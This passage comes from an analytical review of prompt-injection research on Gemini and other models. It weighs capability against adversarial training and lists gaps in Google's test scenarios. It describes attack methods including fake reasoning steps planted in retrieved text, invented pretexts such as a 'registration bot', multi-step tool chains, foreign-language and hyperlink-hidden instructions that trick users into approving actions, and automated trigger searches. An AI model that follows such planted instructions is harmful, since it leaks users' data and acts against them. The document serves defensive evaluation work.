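Flash could evidently also use defensive instructions better than the table shows when they came right before its response. Placing a description and a single example after the retrieved email, instead of at the start, reduced Actor-Critic's success rate against Flash to 19.8%. Pro's advantage may therefore have come partly from being better at following early instructions over a long input, which is a narrower capability than judging whether an email is hostile.

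Spotlighting, a defence that marks retrieved text, gave the reverse result. The Actor-Critic attack succeeded 3% of the time against Flash and 33.4% against Pro. But Flash returned an empty response in 67.8% of those conversations, which accounts for much of its apparent security.

More recent work also suggests that a developer's instructions have more effect on more capable models. *BASIS* (2026) tested six models with defensive prompts worded at six strengths, and found that the effect of model size depended heavily on the wording. With weak wording, larger models could still follow planted instructions. In *INFUSE*, explicit instructions to ignore injections lowered the ASR of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 68.6 points on a set of especially vulnerable tasks, the largest drop among five models. But Qwen3-4B had the lowest ASR with these instructions, at 1.4%, so a model doesn't have to be large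 to benefit.

### Reasoning time

The strongest evidence that greater capability brings robustness comes from models that reason before they respond. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation for reasoning while under attack. Robustness improved across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks approached zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not tailor the reasoning to the attack. They also found important exceptions where more computation did not help.

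Google's researchers cited this work when they made an exception for "intentional reasoning". A model that reasons before acting has a chance to check where an instruction came from. But the experiment varied how long a given model reasoned, not how capable it was. It shows that a model can use its existing ability for defence, but not that a more capable model will do so unprompted.

Evidence from competitions is weaker. In the 2025 Gray Swan study, reasoning improved the robustness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. Reasoning also helped Kimi K2 only slightly, as replayed attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

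*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that model size did not explain the difference. On this account, training on attacks gives the model a basis for reasoning about them, so the two methods reinforce each other. If so, adversarial fine-tuning would make every later improvement in Gemini's reasoning add more robustness.

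Reasoning also gives attackers something new to exploit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning makes small open models more robust when the reasoning is hidden, but found that it consistently makes them less robust when an attacker can see the intermediate steps. Attackers can also imitate a model's reasoning. Planting fake reasoning steps in the retrieved text was the most effective strategy in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, although most of the models had their reasoning switched off. Wallace and colleagues describe an automated attacker that wrote a search result resembling the target model's reasoning and citing an invented policy. The target treated this text as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated private data.

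### Capability or training in the later Gemini models

Gemini 4's low attack success rates in outside tests could come from greater capability, better injection training or both. Google has published nothing that separates them. Results for the Gemini 3 generation are a reason to doubt that capability alone is responsible. In *INFUSE*, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 92.5% of the tasks without attacks, compared with 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But attacks succeeded against the newer model 41.9% of the time, the highest rate of all 19 models, compared with 17.6% for the older one.

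The larger models, by contrast, became more robust, but unevenly. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on several benchmarks through Google's public interface, which may include safeguards outside the model. On AgentDojo, where the planted instructions ask for harmful actions, the ASR was 27.9% for 2.5 Flash and 2.3% for 3 Pro. On SEP, where they are mostly harmless extra requests, it was 76.9% and 74.6%. Gemini 3 Pro was much better at refusing harmful actions but hardly any better at treating retrieved text as data rather than instructions. OpenAI's models show a similar split. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the ASR fell from 20.4% to 0.2% on AgentDojo but rose from 37.4% to 52.6% on SEP.

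Training on examples of attacks could produce this pattern by teaching a model to resist whatever resembles an attack. Good judgement could also produce it, because a capable model might decide that a harmless request is worth answering. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the robustness of GPT-5.6 to adversarial training against their automated attacker, which had found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Those models had become steadily more capable, but that had not been enough to protect them.

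Any robustness in Gemini 4 seems most likely to come from a combination of factors, with training contributing much of it. This is an inference from other models, and Google could have changed how much each factor contributes.

### The experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would need several models of increasing capability from one family, each in two versions that differ only in whether they had injection training. Chen and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have trained models of different sizes with the same complete recipe, but could not afford it. Their results for two Llama models are the nearest substitute:

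| Model | ASR without injection training | ASR after Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The attack uses each model's internal parameters to search for a string of tokens that makes that model print the word "Hacked". Training helped both models a great deal, but the larger one, Llama 3.3, was still more than twice as easy to attack afterwards as the smaller one, Llama 3.1. Any model can print one word, so the larger model's greater skill at completing tasks cannot explain the gap. It was either more likely to follow the injected instruction or easier for the search to exploit. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 3.3 is a later release and the researchers used different training settings for the two models.

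A full version of the experiment would distinguish the possible meanings of Google's claim. If capability helps the attacker, the attack success rate (ASR) against models without adversarial fine-tuning should rise with capability. If capability helps the defense but isn't enough on its own, those models should stay vulnerable at every capability level, while the fine-tuned models should become safer as they become more capable. If capability never helps the defense, more capable fine-tuned models should be no safer, even with time to reason.

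Each model would need its own adaptive attack, repeated several times. The researchers should count the conversations in which a model tries to obey the trigger but fails, as with "PLACEHOLDER", separately from those in which it ignores the trigger. They would also have to decide what "the same training" means. If every model gets identical examples, the most capable ones may find them too easy, but if each gets examples that defeat it, the models' training data will also differ. Running the experiment both ways would show how much this choice affects the answer. Google already has the attack methods, the training procedure and models of several sizes.

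## What the test scenarios leave unmeasured

Google measured attack success rates (ASRs) for Gemini 2.5 in a narrow situation, where a user who has mentioned a secret asks for a summary and a planted message tries to make Gemini leak the secret through a function call. Assistants face many other attacks, and a low ASR in this test doesn't show that Gemini would resist them. But in a few respects, the test probably exaggerates the danger.

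### One extra function call, made at once

In Google's test, the attacker needs Gemini to make one function call that the user did not request, in the same turn that it reads the trigger. The secret is already in the conversation, so Gemini only has to copy it. Google did not report testing attacks that need a chain of calls or attacks in which Gemini acts in a later turn.

An attack that chains several tool calls is harder to complete. If Gemini followed each of three planted steps 80% of the time, independently, the whole attack would work only 51% of the time. But a chain can reach more people, because it can target information the user never mentioned to the assistant. With two calls, an attacker could have the assistant search the mailbox for a passport scan and then send whatever it finds.

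Suppose 2% of users have a passport number in the current conversation and 40% have one somewhere in their mailbox (both figures are invented). A single-call attack with an ASR of 54% would succeed in stealing the number from about 1% of all users. A two-call attack that worked 20% of the time would succeed against 8%. The ASR for single-call attacks could therefore fall while the number of people at risk stayed high.

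Chains of this kind can work on AI assistants. Nasr and colleagues found a trigger that listed several steps in order, starting with inviting an outsider to a company's Slack workspace and adding him to a channel. It succeeded against an assistant defended by prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved content.

Delayed actions can defeat the rule that the assistant must ask the user before doing anything risky, because a planted message can lead the user to give approval by mistake. The security company SafeBreach demonstrated this on Gemini with WhatsApp and text message notifications, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026).

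In one example, a Chinese speaker travelling in Thailand receives a message that asks in Chinese whether to turn on the desk lamp. Thai text after the question tells Gemini to ignore the Chinese and switch off the room's lights. The traveller takes the Thai for garbled characters and says yes. Another version hides the real question in a hyperlink, which Gemini skips when it reads a message aloud, so the user approves something they never heard.

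The researchers warned that attackers could do more harm than switching off a light, for example by changing phone numbers in a user's contacts and using them for fraud. SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, three months after Google published its results for Gemini 2.5. Google mitigated it in mid-November by improving a content classifier. That fix is outside the model, so it doesn't show whether adversarial fine-tuning helps against delayed actions. The demonstration shows that an attack pattern missing from Google's published tests was possible in a Google product, but not how often the attack would work.

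### Stealing one short secret

All the published results measure theft of a short piece of text. Google's researchers also tested financial transactions but did not report the results, so it is unclear whether the training made Gemini any safer at handling them.

Some other goals may be easier for an attacker. Stealing a passport number requires Gemini to find the number in the conversation and copy it exactly. A payment requires only an account number and an amount, and the attacker can put both in the trigger, so a model that follows the injected instructions has fewer ways to get the call wrong. But Gemini may be more likely to refuse to make a payment than to send an email. Without the unpublished results, we can't tell whether payment attacks would succeed more or less often.

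An attack may also need no function call. A planted email could make the assistant leave another message out of its summary, or falsely tell the user that a meeting has moved. Google's success function scores such an attack 0, the same as a good summary, because nothing leaked.

The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed included an attack that combines an omission with a function call. When the user asks which emails are urgent, text in a fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary answer and may lose money by missing the deadline. For two of the competition's 41 scenarios, the organisers judged success from the assistant's reply alone, which Google's test never does.

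### Attacks that resemble the user's own task

In Google's test, the attacker wants the model to email a passport number to a stranger, which is unrelated to the user's request to summarise an email. A model could therefore do well by learning not to send anything after a request for a summary. The User Instruction Classifier, which helped Google select safe responses for training, checks for the same mismatch between request and action. Neither the learned rule nor the classifier would help much if the user had asked the assistant to deal with their unread mail, because sending emails would then be part of the task.

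Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to what the assistant was already doing. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a backdoor (a hidden way into the program) instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in that competition, which suggests that Google's training left it vulnerable to attacks of this type.

The organisers did not vary the resemblance and left that to future work, so the competition doesn't show how much the resemblance itself helped. Participants also knew more than a real attacker usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues described their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

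An attacker can also invent a connection between the injected instruction and the user's task. In one scenario from Nasr and colleagues, the user asks who is attending an event, and the attacker wants the assistant to email a stranger. In a trigger that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker claimed that the participant list was provisional and that a "registration bot" at the stranger's address would send the final one. If that were true, emailing the address would be a sensible way to answer the user's question.

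Google's searches could produce such stories, so its results partly cover them. The results don't cover requests for which the harmful call would look plausible without any story. Google could measure this by keeping the secret and the trigger the same and changing only the user's request, from a summary to a reply to a forwarded message. Also counting the emails that Gemini rightly sent would show how often the model ignores legitimate instructions, another figure that Google has not published.

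### One request, synthetic conversations and two tools

Google kept the system instructions and the user's query fixed throughout each test. The attacker's objective is an average over both conversation histories *h* and user requests *u*, but with the request fixed at *u*₀, the test measures only

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\,S(M(h, u_0, t))\,\big]$$

The 500 held-out conversations test whether a trigger works on people with different secrets, but not on people who ask for different things. A trigger that starts with "before you summarise this" may work much less well if the user asks whether Anna has replied. Google's figures may therefore overstate how well a single trigger would work on the public. They could also understate it for assistants with different system instructions. If a developer tells the assistant to finish tasks without asking questions, it may also be more likely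 to carry out planted steps.

Gemini generated the test conversations, and they are probably tidier than real ones. In a real mailbox, the trigger might arrive among newsletters and long chains of quoted replies. That clutter could make the model less likely to act on the trigger, or it could make the trigger look less suspicious. Only a test on realistic mailboxes would show which effect is stronger.

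Google published results for adaptive attacks on only two tools, email and the calendar. TAP's success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 41 percentage points between these fairly similar tools, so the rate for a third, such as one that deletes files or pays bills, is hard to predict. Google's static test included other tools, but not an attacker who adapts.

Google tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on both plain text and JSON, but did not run the full set of JSON tests on Gemini 2.5. This omission matters because many tools return their results as JSON. JSON's labelled fields might help a model recognise that it is reading data, but an attacker could also imitate them, for instance by adding a field that looks like an official instruction to the assistant.

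### Triggers in English text

The triggers were mostly in English. Google's researchers tested other languages by translating existing triggers. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the triggers but raised it for some weak ones.

The drop doesn't by itself show that Gemini is safer in other languages, because regression to the mean would tend to produce it even if Gemini were equally vulnerable in all of them. A search picks a trigger because its exact wording works well, often after many rounds of revision. Almost any change to that wording, including a paraphrase in English, will tend to weaken a strong trigger. A weak trigger can't get much weaker and has more room to improve.

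A fairer test would run the whole search in another language, such as Thai, so that the triggers were optimized against Gemini in that language as they had been in English. The average also understates the importance of the improvement in some weak triggers, because an attacker can translate a trigger into twenty languages with almost no effort and send only the version that works best.

Attackers already use such variations. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues tried several languages, deliberate misspellings and encodings such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy, however. In the SafeBreach attack, the Thai text instead hid the instruction from the user, whom Google's test does not include.

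Google's test also covers only triggers that reach the model as text, whereas an agent that operates a computer reads them from screenshots. In the competition's computer-use scenarios, attackers hid instructions in places such as sidebars and advertisements, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked nearly twice as often as in scenarios with ordinary tools. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the screenshots may not be the reason, but results from text emails clearly can't substitute for tests of computer use.

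### The same searches in training and testing

Google used the same three searches to seed the training examples and to test the fine-tuned model, so its figures don't measure how well Gemini would resist attacks generated by other methods.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It tested three published defences that train a model on attacks: StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which target prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. All three failed against attackers much stronger than those in their original tests.

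One of these attackers was a language model trained with reinforcement learning. For each example, it ran 32 separate sessions of five rounds, proposing a text, seeing the target's response and a score, and then revising the text. The researchers updated the attacking model as it went. It succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and had a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers. In most of its attempts, the planted text imitated system instructions, which neither the user nor the attacker can normally write.

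For Meta-SecAlign, the researchers used an evolutionary search. It kept a varied pool of promising triggers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, while another model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also ran it on other models without any added defence, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes this one of the few adaptive tests by outsiders of a model with Google's training. These are the results on a sample of 80 AgentDojo scenarios:

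| Model | ASR, static attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign 70B is Llama 3.3 70B with added training against injections. The search needed more than twice as many queries after that training, but the outcome hardly changed. It needed no more queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against the original Llama, which suggests that Google's training gave Gemini little protection in these scenarios.

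This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after test, since nobody ran the search on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without adversarial fine-tuning. Such a version might have failed even sooner. The attacking model was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be unusually good at writing attacks that work on another copy of itself.

The 100% also cannot be compared directly with 63.8%, the highest rate Google measured for the same model. Google looked for one trigger that works on as many users as possible, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched for a new trigger in every scenario. If *Sᵢ(t)* is 1 when trigger *t* works in case *i* and 0 otherwise, then for any set of triggers and *n* cases,

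$$\max_{t}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(t)\;\;\le\;\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{t}\,S_i(t)$$

The left side is Google's measure and the right side is the one in the table. If three triggers each work on a different third of users, the left side is 33% and the right side is 100%. An attacker who can tailor the trigger to each victim will therefore succeed at least as often as Google's attack success rate indicates, and perhaps far more often.

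Google's published figures also leave out human attackers. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, human participants as a group beat the search, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers thought the search would improve considerably with several independent runs, because its results varied so much between runs.

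Google currently uses human attackers. Gavish described specialist teams that attack Google's products while posing as realistic users, and live hacking events where outside researchers can try features before release. These attackers should try a wider range of ideas on Gemini than three automated searches could, but Google has not published their success rates.

Gavish also explained that Google splits its generated variations of known attacks into a training set and a validation set for the machine-learning filters it uses alongside the model. A filter may therefore be tested on close variants of attacks it was trained on. This is a sensible way to check whether the filter catches variations on known attacks, but it can't show how the filter would handle a new kind of attack.

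### How many users one trigger could affect

To see what the published rates would mean in practice, suppose an attacker sends the same trigger to 10,000 users, all in exactly the situation that Google tested. The ranges below allow only for sampling error in a test with 500 conversations.

| Scenario for Gemini 2.5 Flash, best TAP trigger | ASR | Expected thefts | Range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
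| Email | 53.6% | 5,360 | 4,920 to 5,800 |
| Calendar | 94.6% | 9,460 | 9,260 to 9,660 |
| Calendar with the Warning defence | 6.2% | 620 | 410 to 830 |

The two calendar rows are the right comparison for measuring the warning's effect, because the 5,360 and 620 figures come from different tools. Even the lowest rate, which would look good on many benchmarks, leaves hundreds of victims.

These numbers depend on several strong assumptions:

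- Every user has the secret in the current conversation and asks for the summary while the trigger is in the retrieved content.
- The assistant has the tool that the attacker needs and runs it without asking for confirmation.
- No spam filter, classifier or other safeguard stops the message.
- Real conversations resemble the synthetic ones.
- Nobody notices the attack and blocks the trigger before it has reached everyone.

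Few of these conditions would hold for everyone on a mailing list. If half the emails reached the inbox and 2% of those recipients were in the tested situation (again, invented numbers), an attacker using the email trigger would steal about 54 secrets from 10,000 users instead of 5,360. With the calendar trigger and the warning, the attacker would steal about 6. But sending email is cheap, and an attacker who emailed a million addresses would still steal about 5,360 secrets with the email trigger.

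### Google's reasons for its choice of scenarios

This kind of arithmetic supports one of Google's reasons for its test design. Its researchers worry most about universal attacks, in which one trigger works on many people. A criminal who wants as many passport numbers as possible needs such a trigger, and Google's measure suits that threat better than most benchmarks do.

The measure is less suited to an attacker with a single valuable target. Someone who wants a particular executive's emails can find out what that person works on and write a trigger to match. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tailored trigger took a median of 13 queries, which would cost very little. However, their attacker could practise on the same system and knew the user's request, which a real attacker would have to guess.

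Google's researchers also wrote that the published scenarios represent a wider set that they keep private. Secrecy is reasonable, since a full list would help attackers and could end up in the training data of future models, but it prevents outsiders from checking how representative the published scenarios are. The same search gave very different results on the two published tools, so Gemini probably does much better on some private scenarios than the published figures suggest, and worse on others.

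### Whether tests of Gemini 3 and 4 filled the gaps

Google's publications about Gemini 3 Pro don't clearly fill any of these gaps. Google claimed that the model was more resistant to prompt injection but didn't describe the test scenarios, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers other risks.

Gemini 4 Argon's launch table seems to fill some of the gaps. If it used Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, as reported, Argon was tested against attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, with goals other than stealing a short secret. But that benchmark replays attacks collected earlier, whereas the greatest strength of Google's 2025 test was that its attacker adapted to the model. PromptArmor's benchmark adds long professional tasks and goals such as installing ransomware, though its attacks also appear to be fixed.

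Google's internal tests, which run simulated attacks through whole Workspace applications, may come closest to covering what the 2025 scenarios left out. Gavish wrote that hardening had reduced the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gave no figures for either. Google also keeps adding new attacks to the data it uses to measure its defences, so its attack success rates from different months would be comparable only if it ran the same attacks each time.
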